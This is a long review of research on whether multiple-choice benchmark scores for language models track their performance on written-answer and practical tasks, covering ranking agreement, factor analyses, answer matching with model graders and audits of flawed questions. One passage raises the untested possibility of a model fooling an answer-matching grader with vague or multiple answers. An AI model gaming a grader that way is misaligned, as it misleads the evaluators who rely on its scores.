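Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove the effect of unequal practice. They tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They tested each model on each benchmark as released, and again after further training on that benchmark's practice questions, which required 1,464 separately trained models.

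Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the models as released, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After the models had equal practice, τ averaged 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs in the same order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

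Two of the benchmarks, NQ-Open and GSM8K, required written answers. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 before the extra training to 0.74 after it. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the multiple-choice MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also brought the rankings on these two into agreement, with a method that needs no practice questions. If answer format were the main reason for the disagreement, extra practice on each test should not have removed so much of it.

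This is good evidence that the two formats can rank models similarly, but the higher agreement applies to what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, meaning its performance after extra training. Most people use a model as its developer released it, so the relevant figure for them is 0.52, which is low enough that a multiple-choice ranking can easily mislead them.

### Multiple-choice and written answers in tests of people

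Examiners have compared people's scores on multiple-choice and written questions for decades, because written answers are expensive to mark. The largest synthesis is Michael Rodriguez's *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items* (2003). He identified 67 studies, of which 29 reported 56 correlations between the formats. The correlations varied widely, and much of the variation depended on whether both versions used the same stem (the question text without its options). With the same stem, the average correlation was close to 1 after correction for measurement error. It was lower with different stems, particularly when the written questions called for essays.

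The correction matters because a short or inconsistently marked test doesn't correlate perfectly even with another version of itself. Suppose two versions of a multiple-choice section would correlate 0.90, two versions of a written section would correlate 0.60, and the multiple-choice and written sections correlate 0.70. The corrected correlation between the formats is 0.70/√(0.90 × 0.60), or about 0.95. The multiple-choice section here predicts the written section better than another written section would. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer found much the same in research on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. Their work mostly supports multiple choice, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that the formats differ.

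The human study closest to software ability is *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items* (Bennett, Rock and Wang, 1990), which analyzed the Advanced Placement computer science exam. It used confirmatory factor analysis, a method for checking how many underlying abilities are needed to explain a set of scores. One model had a separate ability for each format, and another had a single ability behind both. The single-ability model fit best in each of two random halves of the students.

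Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, found that the written sections of the computer science and chemistry exams mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections, but that the written answers also had a little in common that the multiple-choice answers didn't share. The clearest hint of a real difference comes from verbal tests. Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, gave 199 eighth-graders the same content in three formats. They found little sign of a format effect in mathematics and weak evidence that written verbal questions measured something different.

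Much larger samples suggest that the format hardly affects how well a test predicts school grades. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) used data from two international school tests. Among 7,581 German pupils, multiple-choice and written-answer reading questions both correlated about 0.5 with grades in German, differing by only 0.01. Among 5,111 pupils who took a mathematics test, the difference was 0.02, in favor of multiple choice. On the reading test, multiple choice was more precise near the average, while written answers were more precise for very weak and very strong readers. If the same were true of language models, multiple choice would be least precise for the strongest models, the ones people most want to compare.

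This evidence does not settle the question for language models. Bennett and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result. The formats may call on overlapping skills, or a one-year course may give students too little opportunity to become good at one skill but not another. The second explanation would not apply to a model trained on millions of exam questions and very little code. Rodriguez's finding about stems also limits the human evidence. A multiple-choice question about a program and a request to repair a large software project have very different stems, so one should not expect the near-perfect correlation between scores on the two.

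### What many models' scores have in common

Researchers have looked for common abilities behind the scores of language models in the same way. The basic factor model treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that benchmark:

score = (weight₁ × ability₁) + (weight₂ × ability₂) + … + error.

Software estimates the weights and abilities that best reproduce the observed correlations. If one ability has a high weight on every test, a cheap test can stand in for an expensive one.

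Kearns describes three influential attempts, each with a somewhat different method. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, derived three factors from the data and named them comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The fit was poor by the usual standards, as they expected with only 29 models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) instead specified factors in advance from a theory of human intelligence. Those factors did not fit the data, and they settled on one general factor plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They had first removed near-duplicates from a leaderboard, which cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591.

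Ruan and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict scores instead of explaining them. Earlier scaling laws predicted a model's performance from the computing power its developer used in training. The "observational" scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues use the model's benchmark scores instead:

1. Collect the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks, including coding tests.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages that preserve the most variation, to reduce the seven scores to three numbers for each model.
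3. Fit an S-shaped curve that turns those three numbers into a score on a new task, using only the weaker models.
4. Use the curve to predict the scores of the stronger models.

These predictions were more accurate than ones based on computing power or model size, and Ruan and colleagues applied the approach to agent tasks as well as to harder exams. This is close to the evidence required for the proxy argument, since the seven benchmarks don't have to resemble an agent's work. But the seven included coding tests, so the result isn't evidence that multiple-choice scores alone are a good proxy.

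In all these studies, one dimension accounts for a large share of the variation:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Share of variation in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | a leaderboard's exams | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues, models as released | 61 | 24 | 70% |
| Kearns, basic factor model | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |

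The percentages are only roughly comparable. Those for Burnell and colleagues and for Kearns are shares of the variation that the factors jointly explain, excluding error terms. The figure from Zhang and colleagues rose from 70% to 86% after equal practice.

### The objection that the scores track model size

A large common dimension would be less impressive if it only showed that bigger models are better at everything, because a buyer can often look up a model's size without testing it. Burnell and colleagues found that the comprehension factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Zhang and colleagues found that their first component closely followed the amount of computing used in training.

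In an invented example, six models of three different sizes all take a multiple-choice test and a test of written work.

| Model | Parameters | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 30% | 14% |
| B | 1 billion | 34% | 10% |
| C | 10 billion | 55% | 39% |
| D | 10 billion | 59% | 35% |
| E | 100 billion | 80% | 64% |
| F | 100 billion | 84% | 60% |

The two tests correlate 0.98 across the six models, which looks like excellent convergent evidence, but the multiple-choice test ranks models correctly only when they differ in size. It gets all 12 of those pairs right and all three same-size pairs wrong. Someone who can run only a 10-billion-parameter model would do better to ignore the test when choosing between C and D.

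Kearns examined how far real scores behave like this, using 19 multiple-choice parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Across 4,395 models, the average rank correlation between two parts was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's parameter count, the average was still 0.48. So the real scores are much less extreme than the invented ones, and most of the agreement doesn't come from parameter count. Some of the remainder may still reflect scale, because developers can train models of the same size on very different amounts of text.

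Kearns's "structured capabilities model" adds language model size to the factor model. Each hidden ability depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, plus a residual for what size doesn't explain. The abilities determine the scores through an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate and levels off at 100%. Fitting this model produced three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation, instead of one dominant factor. The first has high weights on simple counting and parsing, the second on reasoning steps and common sense, and the third on problems that require keeping track of several changes. Kearns concludes that the single general ability was an illusion produced by model size.

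The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the adjustment for size. All three factors in the structured model also still correlate moderately with size. Adding size improved two measures of fit that penalize extra complexity, but made other measures of fit slightly worse.

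Kearns then tested prediction by holding out one of the 19 parts at a time. He estimated ability from the other 18, fitted the curve to the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out part, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale rather than in percentage points, was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better than the observational laws on 12 of the 19 parts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One part, "temporal sequences", accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error.

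The much larger gap between either method and size alone supports the case for multiple choice, because it shows that scores on some reasoning tasks help predict performance on others beyond what a model's size can predict. However, every predictor and target in this experiment was a multiple-choice task from the same collection, so the experiment can't show that the scores predict written or practical work.

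### How well scores predict other results

*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested how well a single rating, built from models' scores on many benchmarks, predicts their results on 66 benchmarks left out of it. The rank correlations averaged between 0.74 and 0.81, depending on which benchmarks went into the rating and how the study screened them. Correlations this high are good enough to separate strong models from weak ones. But the rating can depend heavily on which benchmarks it includes. When the study added four copies of one benchmark to a plain average of standardized scores, the 354 models moved almost six places in the ranking on average. A weighting that discounts redundant benchmarks reduced this to less than one place.

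*RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark about predicting what happens when a company changes something, ranked 12 models and compared that ranking with how well the same models forecast the effects of real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, and the higher-ranked model was the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. The benchmark predicted forecasting performance better than LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, although the study added that comparison afterwards. The result supports the idea that a proxy can work, at least when it closely matches its target. It is uncertain, though, because the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and a separate test could not firmly establish that the 12 models differed in forecasting ability at all (p = 0.07).

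Telling closely matched models apart is difficult in any format. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 39 models on tasks such as summarization. In summarization, 7 of the 38 pairs of neighboring models (18.4%) had confidence intervals that did not overlap. In topic extraction only one pair did, and in question answering 16 models were statistically tied for first place. Multiple choice has an advantage here because questions are easy to add. But extra questions only reduce random error, and in the invented example above they would just make the tester more confident in choosing the wrong model. Rankings can also change when models write their own answers, though multiple choice seems to be a better proxy when models reason before they see the options.

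Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, describe a case where strong benchmark results did not carry over to a different kind of task. They invented languages with rules that contradict the usual patterns of text, described the rules in English without examples, and asked models to use them. The hardest task combined about 17 rules and required a translation made up mostly of numbers and punctuation marks. The researchers ran each model 50 times and scored how closely each output matched the answer key, from 0 to 1. The median score was 0 for both Llama-3-70B, which has scored 79.5% on MMLU and 93.0% on the harder part of ARC, and OLMo-2-32B, which has scored 77.3% on MMLU. GPT-4o's median was 0.06.

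Their main finding favors the models, which followed most of the invented rules at least partly. But they think the most plausible explanation for the contrast with the benchmark scores is that some benchmarks lack construct validity. The contrast alone can't establish this, since a very hard test produces low scores even if an easier test of the same ability is valid. The benchmarks they cite also include GSM8K, which requires written answers, so the multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation.

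The results for Qwen3-32B are more informative because Zimmerman and colleagues tested it both with and without a chain of thought. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, it has scored 90.9% with a chain of thought and 85.7% without. On the translation task, its median was 0.65 with a chain of thought and no higher than GPT-4o's 0.06 without. MMLU-Redux ranked the two versions correctly, but the five-point gap gave no reason to expect that one would often come close to the correct translation and the other almost never would.

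## The case for grading answers the model writes itself

Defenders of the proxy view accept that writing an answer differs from picking one, but they rely on scores on the two tasks rising and falling together. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that testers no longer need to rely on this, because language models can now grade written answers cheaply and accurately.

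### Producing an answer and choosing one

When a model sees only the question and writes its own response, the grader has to decide whether that response is correct. If only one text is correct, software can check whether the response matches it exactly. Usually many texts are correct, because people can phrase the same answer in different ways.

Multiple choice avoids this difficulty by showing the model one correct answer, a, along with distractors w₁ to wₙ from outside A_Q. Only a counts as correct, so grading is trivial. But the model now only has to separate a from a few wrong answers, rather than find a member of A_Q among all possible texts. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained on the options alone could often do this without seeing the question.

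One of their examples comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without the options, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. The nearest options are 2.3 and 3.2, so a model that made this mistake with the options in view could notice the error and try again. The options also give a second hint, because zero is the only one without a unit.

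Chandak and colleagues work out when choosing an answer is easier than producing one by comparing both with checking, which means deciding whether a given answer is right. Anyone who can check answers can also choose, by checking each option in turn. But someone who can choose can't necessarily check, because choosing relies on the guarantee that one option is correct. If a question has only one correct answer, producing it is usually harder than checking it. Someone who can produce the answer can compare it with any answer they are given, but someone who can only check might have to test an enormous number of possible texts to find it.

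When a question has many correct answers, writing one can be easier than picking the correct option from a list. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one an extra link, but finding the only such pair among four pairs of large, tangled networks can take much more work. If S is the set of possible texts and A_Q is the set of correct answers, picking texts at random and checking each one takes |S|/|A_Q| tries on average, so the search gets shorter as the number of correct answers grows.

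Most exam questions have few correct answers, so choosing an answer should be easier than writing one. This held on MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where models did far better at choosing answers than at checking or writing them. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly solved both benchmarks in multiple-choice form, while models with 32 billion parameters wrote correct answers to only about 60% of the questions.

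### How answer matching works

Answer matching reuses the key of an existing benchmark:

1. The tester removes the options from a question and keeps the correct one as the reference answer.
2. The model being tested receives the question alone, reasons about it, and puts its final answer between tags.
3. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the final answer and the reference answer. It decides whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question.
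4. The score is the share of answers that match.

Many researchers already use models as judges without giving them a reference answer. Such a judge has to decide whether R belongs to A_Q, which for an exam question often means solving it. A matcher only has to recognize a paraphrase or convert a unit, so it can grade questions that it could not answer. On the entropy question, a judge that made Gemma's mistake would accept 2.89. A matcher would reject it because the reference answer is zero, and that comparison requires no thermodynamics.

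### How well each method agrees with the correct marks

Chandak and colleagues compared the grading methods answer by answer. The percentage of matching verdicts would be a misleading measure, because a grader that approves everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time if 70% of the answers are right. They used Scott's π instead, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

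Pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree. If the graders mark shares p and q of the answers correct, and m is the average of p and q, then chance agreement is

Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)².

Perfect agreement gives a π of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For the grader that approves everything, p is 0.7, q is 1 and m is 0.85, so chance agreement is 0.745 and π is about −0.18.

Rule-based software can check the final answers on MATH, which gives a trustworthy set of marks. The table shows how closely each method matched those marks when Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered the hardest problems.

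| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a judge without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model checks each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Comparing the likelihoods of the options (cloze) | 0.07 |

A tiny model with the reference answer graded far better than a model about 400 times its size did without it. Checking each option separately, where the model must accept the right option and reject all the others, gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But at those accuracies, a π of 0.43 means this method gave the wrong verdict on about 28% of the problems. The two accuracies were close because wrong passes and wrong failures nearly canceled out.

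The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. Matchers and judges grade the same written answers that the software grades, but the model answers again from a different prompt in the multiple-choice methods. Even a second written attempt would not succeed on exactly the same problems as the first. However, this inconsistency should produce errors about equally in both directions, and 85% of the errors in ordinary multiple choice were problems the model got right with options and wrong without them. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the format, including the lucky guesses it allows.

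Software cannot verify answers in ordinary prose, so two members of the team hand-graded responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They used web searches and calculators to grade about 800 responses per benchmark from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and had only one correct answer. The comparison used the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that met both criteria.

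On both sets, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the other human did, and a matcher with only 4 billion parameters came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse, and multiple choice did worse than these judges. Over 80% of the errors made by the strongest of these judges came from accepting wrong answers.

The questions covered so many specialist subjects that the human graders could only compare each response with the reference answer, which is itself answer matching. Their agreement with the models is good evidence that a model can do this matching, but not that the reference answers are right. A wrong reference answer would lead to wrong grades in answer matching, just as it does in multiple choice.

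The result also depends on using recent models as graders. Llama 2 7B, released in July 2023, agreed with the human graders only about as well as multiple choice did, or slightly better, so testers at that time had a good reason to keep using multiple choice.

### What changes in scores, rankings and costs

Chandak and colleagues then ran 17 models in both formats. On the suitable GPQA-Diamond questions, scores fell by over 20% when models had to write their answers, and the best model scored 60%. Blind guessing can't explain the whole fall. A model that solves 60% of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest would score about 70%, but a score that fell by over 20% to 60% must have started above 75%. The rest of the difference could come from eliminating distractors, from cues in the wording, or from noticing that a calculated answer isn't on the list.

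Rankings changed too, which matters more to people who defend benchmarks as a way to rank models. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the paper, makes that defense in his essay on benchmarks. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, possibly because their developers train them for conversation. Some of these changes were statistically significant, whereas switching between three matchers produced no significant changes in rank.

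When models reasoned before answering, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice with DeepSeek v3 as the matcher, and less with Llama 4 Scout. Models wrote longer responses when they had options, because they often solved the problem first and then, if their answer wasn't listed, started again or went through the options one by one. Running the matcher added little to the cost. Scoring multiple choice from the probabilities of the four answer letters would still cost less than either method, because it requires no written response. The comparison leaves out the human effort of finding suitable questions.

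### Questions that answer matching cannot handle

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues used a model to discard such questions from the 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, which left 5,500. They drew a sample of 800 from these, balanced by subject, and the human graders accepted 493. If that sample is representative, only about 28% of MMLU-Pro is suitable for answer matching. They kept a larger share of GPQA-Diamond, 126 of its 198 questions.

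The filtering also changed what the tests cover. Questions with numerical answers survived more often, so the remaining MMLU-Pro questions lean towards science and engineering, with far fewer from law, history and psychology. This reduces one threat to validity, irrelevant variation from the options, but adds another by underrepresenting the subjects where answers are least clear-cut. The same filter would probably damage LogiQA badly, since the question of what follows if D is on the team has several good answers. A test of logical reasoning that kept only questions with a unique short answer would leave out much of what people do when they draw conclusions from a text.

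Chandak and colleagues suggest rewriting questions to be more specific, or listing several reference answers. Neither helps much when there are too many correct answers to list. A good translation may not resemble the reference translation, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may be entirely different. Correct programs can differ just as much, but testers can run them instead of comparing them with a reference. Chandak and colleagues accept that such tasks need other kinds of grading, including judges that follow a list of criteria.

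Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. As far as anyone knows, none of the models they tested was gaming the matcher, but developers optimize for whatever score the public watches. Multiple-choice scoring is much harder to fool this way, so they suggest publishing those scores as well. A model that excels only when another model grades it would then look suspicious.

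### The same material in several formats

Other researchers have compared formats without answer matching, and their results are less one-sided. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave five models 300 problems from GSM8K and 300 simple deduction problems. They posed each problem in short-answer, true-or-false and multiple-choice form, with "Something else" as the last multiple-choice option. They also had people check the reasoning. The table shows the share of correct final answers on the GSM8K problems, with five options.

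| Model | Written answer | Options, correct answer always listed | Options, "Something else" correct in a fifth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.3% | 89.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 83.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 77.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7% | 67.3% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0% | 10.7% | 11.7% |

Listing answer options slightly raised the scores of three models when the correct answer was always included, but it hardly affected GPT-4o and sharply lowered the score of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. That model reasoned correctly through 46.3% of the problems with options, nearly as many as without them, but then usually failed to pick the matching option. Multiple choice therefore underestimates the ability of a model this weak. On the deduction problems, options raised Llama 3 8B's score from 53.7% to 69.7% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 52.7% to 38.3%.

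The "Something else" option also makes the earlier experiments with "none of the above" harder to interpret. When "Something else" was the correct answer to every GSM8K problem, GPT-3.5 chose it only 16.7% of the time, although its reasoning was correct for 80.0% of the problems. Song and colleagues found that models sometimes kept recalculating to try to reach one of the listed numbers. A model can therefore score low on such questions because it solves the problems but then rejects its own answers. Models also sometimes picked the right option after faulty reasoning. All five models are old, and Song and colleagues ran each question once.

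*RuozhiBench* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice absurd premises, using 677 trick questions from a Chinese internet forum, such as why a laptop's fan is still loud after someone has pressed the mute button. In the open version, models wrote replies, and three other models, given an explanation of the trick, graded them from 0 to 4. In the choice version, models picked the better of two replies. Claude 3 Haiku came first in the open version and ninth in the choice version, while GPT-4o rose from sixth to second.

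The two rankings are still fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the 16 models that have published scores in both versions. But much of this agreement comes from small models ranking near the bottom in both, as one would expect if the scores partly track model size. Someone choosing among the top nine models would see very different rankings in the two versions.

It is hard to say which version to trust. Zhai and colleagues created the choice version because the graders disagreed so much. Even after Zhai and colleagues averaged repeated ratings, the scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B differed by at least two points on about half of the replies. The graders had an explanation of the trick but no reference reply to match, since a good reply to an absurd question can take many forms. Any mistakes the graders made are also in the choice version's answer key, because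 Zhai and colleagues used the same graders' scores to pick the good reply in each pair.

The largest gaps between formats come from a test of art history. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested 12 models on 871 questions in seven formats, drawn from Italian school exercises and the American Advanced Placement exam. Six models scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on these but 23.9% when it had to fill in blanks without a word list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% but 6.2% when it had to find the incorrect words in a text. Spinaci and colleagues conclude that having knowledge and using it are distinct capabilities, and that tests in a single format overestimate what models can reliably do.

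Their results show that a multiple-choice score is a poor predictor of scores on the other formats, but they don't isolate the difference between choosing an answer and producing one. The hardest format, finding incorrect words, is also a selection task. Filling in blanks was about as hard with a word list (55% average success) as without one (57%). If producing the words were the main obstacle, the list should have helped.

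Language and scoring also vary with the format. All the English questions are multiple-choice, and all the other formats are in Italian. A statistical adjustment for language can therefore use only the multiple-choice questions, and there it compares an American exam with Italian exercises on Renaissance painting. Only some formats give partial credit. Software graded the open blanks by how closely their text resembled the expected answer, so it could reject a synonym that a matcher would accept.

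How well models handle the question format may matter as much as what they know. Spinaci and colleagues reran every question, asking models to justify their answers in two to four sentences. On multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, this changed each model's score by at most 4 points. On fill-in-the-blank questions with a word list, the changes ranged from a loss of 35.0 points to a gain of 40.9. Reasoning may help a model recall a fact, but such large changes in both directions suggest that the instructions themselves affected how well models completed the exercise. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still scored 78.8% on finding incorrect words, so a strong model can do that task.

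### How far current tests have moved to written answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a well-known test for language models with 2,500 questions from experts in over 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. According to the research group Epoch AI, about 80% of the questions require a short written answer that matches the reference, and the rest are multiple-choice with at least five options. Chandak and colleagues count the exam as an early adopter of answer matching because a model compares each response with the reference answer.

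When *Humanity's Last Exam* first appeared, Scale AI reported that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 55.5% in tests by Artificial Analysis. Written answers evidently don't keep a test difficult for long. They also don't make this exam open-ended, because its questions must have a known, unambiguous and easily verified solution.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the set's response type as "open answer". The model gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, and GPT-5.6 Luna compares the answer with the reference. The label refers only to the form of the reply, so some questions may still list options in their text.

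HLE-Diamond is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main index, none of which has multiple choice as its response type. GPQA-Diamond was in the index until September 2026, when the company dropped it as saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company still uses multiple choice outside the index, with four options per question in a multilingual test and ten in a test about images.

Another test in the index, AA-Omniscience, lets a model decline to answer, which ordinary multiple choice doesn't. Its net score on 3,000 factual questions deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining, which discourages guessing. Together, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond make up 25% of the index. Tasks that a model must carry out, such as changing the code of a real project or producing files for a business, make up 60%.

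## The case for repairing multiple-choice questions

Answer matching tends to discard law, history and psychology questions, and it needs a second model to do the grading. Testers who want to avoid either problem can try to write better multiple-choice questions instead. Schools have been practicing this for more than a century, since a Kansas reading test of 1914. The argument for repair is that most of the trouble with benchmarks comes from badly written questions and careless scoring, which examiners know how to catch but benchmark makers often don't look for. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control.

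### Faults in the format and faults in the questions

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue for repair but concede that some faults are inherent in the format. A question with one keyed answer is a poor test of matters on which reasonable people differ. For example, one commonsense question asks how Ash feels after making up for a failed test, with the options "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". The keyed answer is "accomplished", but people who rated the options found "proud" more plausible. Choosing an answer is also a different skill from producing one, and multiple-choice questions that test more than recall and simple application are hard to write.

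The format also differs from what people ask models to do. About 71% of the tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple-choice, but Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber estimate that only about 7% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something. They would keep multiple choice for reading comprehension and for telling true statements from false ones. For an ability such as coding, they advise testing the task itself, so although they defend repairing multiple-choice questions, they don't propose using the repaired questions to measure software ability.

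They consider four other faults repairable: questions that leaked into training data, questions without a single right answer, options that give the answer away, and tests that have become too easy. For leaks, they suggest replacing questions regularly, as exam boards do. To discourage guessing, testers can deduct points for wrong answers and let models abstain, or ask for a probability for each option. Testers can also pair two questions that have the same options but opposite answers, so that a model that uses only the options gets just one right.

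To find questions that are hard for the right reasons, they recommend item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model together with two properties of each question. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability θ answers correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If a is 1, a model two units abler has an 88% chance. A negative a means that weaker models do better on the question than stronger ones, which suggests a wrong key. The share of models that answer correctly can't reveal this. If only the best of ten models solves one question and only the worst solves another, both have a success rate of 10%.

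### Writing a fair question

Examiners' rules for writing questions have a common aim, which is that people who know the answer should be able to find it and people who don't should have to guess. Balepur and colleagues use a list of 19 rules from a 2006 study of nursing exams. These matter most:

- Only one option is defensible.
- The options match in grammar, length and detail, so that the correct one isn't conspicuously longer or more careful.
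- No option is an outlier in kind, such as the only drink in a list of household items.
- Every distractor is plausible. A question about a probability shouldn't offer 1.5.
- The question states the whole problem clearly before the reader gets to the options.

One of their examples of faulty writing reads "Will happen to the number of islands if the planet's temperature rises?" The options are that they will increase, that nothing will happen, that they will shrink, and that they will double. The first word of the question is missing. Anyone can rule out "double", because if it were right, "increase" would be right too. "Shrink", presumably the intended answer, could refer to the size of the islands instead of their number. The number might even increase, since a rising sea can cut hills off from the mainland. A better version would be:

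Warmer weather melts much of the world's ice on land. What happens to the area of a low, gently sloping tropical island if the ground under it neither rises nor sinks?

1. It gets larger.
2. It stays the same.
3. It gets smaller.

The solver still has to work out that the melting ice raises the sea and that the sea then covers more of the island. Only one answer is defensible, and the options are alike in length and kind. But any fourth option would overlap with one of these three, so a blind guess now succeeds a third of the time instead of a quarter.

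### BenchMarker's audit of twelve benchmarks

BenchMarker is a program that uses language models to check existing questions for three flaws. To find questions that models may have memorized, it searches Google for each question with its answer, then uses GPT-5 to check whether the same question appears in the results. A page that only states the relevant fact doesn't count.

To find giveaways in the options, BenchMarker shows three models the options alone. They pick an answer and guess what the question was. If they pick correctly but guess the wrong question, BenchMarker reports a shortcut. If they also guess the right question, it treats the problem as solved more or less as intended. To find writing errors, it prompts a model to check each of the 19 rules separately, with a definition and six examples each time.

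Balepur and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with 8,042 human judgments. The table shows the agreement for the best search set-up and for strong single models. Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement, much as Scott's π does.

| Flaw | Model | Same verdict as the person | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question appears online | GPT-5 with Google | 71% | 0.44 |
| Shortcut in the options | GPT-5 | 82% | 0.61 |
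| Writing error, benchmark questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0.53 |
| Writing error, student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.33 |

The 86% agreement in the last row is lower than the 93% a program would have achieved by never reporting an error, because people found so few errors in the student exams. The published figures imply that people had not found most of the errors Gemini reported in these exams.

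False alarms matter because each question is checked against 19 rules. Suppose a model wrongly reports a broken rule 10% of the time, independently for each rule. Then 58% of perfectly written questions would appear to break two or more rules, which the nursing study called unacceptable. BenchMarker rates over 90% of questions as unacceptable by that standard in seven of the 12 benchmarks it checked, and those percentages are probably too high.

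Differences between benchmarks are more trustworthy, because the same program measured them all. HellaSwag questions, which ask for the best continuation of a short text, break about eight rules each, while MMLU questions, which come from student exams, break a little over two. One of HellaSwag's violations is unavoidable, since the rules forbid asking the reader to complete a sentence. Exam questions had fewer writing errors but appeared online more often, partly because students post them on flashcard sites. BenchMarker found 45% of its MMLU sample online, but it also found 47% of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions whose creators wrote the questions themselves.

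Ten models averaged 75% on questions with two or more reported writing errors and 84% on the others, counting each benchmark equally. Bad writing may therefore lower scores, whereas the usual worry is that multiple choice inflates them. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of bad writing from that of long, technical content, which may make questions harder anyway and gives writers more chances to break a rule. On MMLU, the models scored 85% on questions that BenchMarker found online and 75% on the rest. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, however, they did slightly worse on the online questions.

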